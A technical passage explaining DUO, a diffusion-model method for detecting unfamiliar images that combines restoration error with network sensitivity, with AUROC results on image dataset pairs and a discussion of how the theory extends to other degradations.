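In the example with two groups, the network's uncertainty still distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With noise of variance 1, the best restoration of y is tanh(y), which changes at a rate of 1 when y = 0 but only 0.42 when y = 1. Noisy copies of unfamiliar images are more often close to 0, where the network switches from one group to the other, so on average its output is more sensitive to small changes in them.

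In DUO, Javid and colleagues combine a measure of this sensitivity with the restoration error:

1. Add noise to the image, run it through the diffusion model and record the output of one layer in the decoder.
2. Change the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, both forwards and backwards, and record how the layer's output changes.
3. Find the three patterns of change with the strongest response and add up their strengths.
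4. Repeat at three noise levels, standardise the results using 500 familiar images, and take a weighted average with the standardised restoration error.

DUO measures sensitivity inside the network because later layers can obscure the signal. To choose a layer without using unfamiliar images, it rotates and flips familiar ones and selects the layer that best distinguishes these copies from the originals. The copies also help set the weights. DUO therefore assumes that a layer sensitive to changes in familiar images, such as a rotated horse, will also help detect unfamiliar ones, such as a house number.

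The table gives AUROCs for some of the 12 pairs in the main test and the average over all 12. Each pair lists the familiar set first.

| Familiar, unfamiliar | Restoration error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
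| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The next-best method, EigenScore, averaged 0.838, and Graham and colleagues' method averaged 0.817. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. DUO also reached 0.952 on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, the other set where ER was weak, though EigenScore did slightly better there.

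Restoration error worked almost perfectly when SVHN was the familiar set and failed when it was the unfamiliar one, as the theory predicts for images that are easy to restore. Not every diffusion-based error fails on house numbers, however. DUO uses squared error after a single denoising step at low to medium noise levels. Graham and colleagues restore images gradually from a wider range of noise levels and also use LPIPS. Their method scored 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one.

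On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DUO performed close to chance and did worse than restoration error alone. Using one extra set of unfamiliar images to choose the layer and noise levels raised its average from 0.897 to 0.920, so choosing them from familiar images alone lowers the average modestly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a newer group of methods that use the process of adding noise and do not reconstruct the image. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) still uses restoration error, but in reinforcement learning, where a program learns actions from recorded data. Its method adds noise to a state or action, restores it, and flags it if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the training errors.

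Javid and colleagues tried DUO on similar data from simulated robots. It detected random movements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But when the familiar data were a mixture that resembled the medium-quality movements in the test, the AUROC was only 0.513 to 0.579.

### What carries over to shrinking and masking

The split into unavoidable error and mismatch applies to any degradation, not just Gaussian noise, as long as the detector uses squared error and treats familiar and unfamiliar images the same way. For example, suppose nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps the first of two pixels and the network has to restore the second. In familiar images, the second pixel is 10 units brighter or darker than the first, with equal probability. In unfamiliar images, it is always 5 units brighter.

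The best restoration of a familiar image repeats the first pixel, which gives the second an error of 100. A network trained on the unfamiliar images would have no error, so U_q is 0. The detector's network repeats the first pixel here too, which gives a mismatch of 25. The gap is 0 − 100 + 25 = −75, so the unfamiliar images again have the smaller error. With ER, E would be 0 for both kinds because the degraded copy already repeats the first pixel, so the subtraction would remove the reversal but E could not distinguish the two kinds.

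Cross-entropy, Zeng and Liu's main error measure, similarly splits into an unavoidable part and a mismatch. The unavoidable part is the remaining uncertainty about each pixel's value, and the mismatch is a KL divergence, which is also never negative. Using cross-entropy instead of squared error therefore does not rule out a reversal.

Other parts of the theory do need Gaussian noise. One is a formula for the mismatch based on the probability densities of the noisy images. Another is the exact link between the network's sensitivity and its uncertainty, which motivates DUO's second signal. A network that restores shrunken or masked images could still be more sensitive to unfamiliar ones, but this would need testing.

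Gaussian noise also guarantees that any noisy copy could have come from a familiar image, however unlikely. The familiar images therefore determine a best restoration for every copy. Shrinking and masking can produce copies that could not have come from any familiar image, such as a uniform square if every familiar image has visible detail. Training then does not determine the right output, so the size of the mismatch depends on how the network behaves outside its training data.
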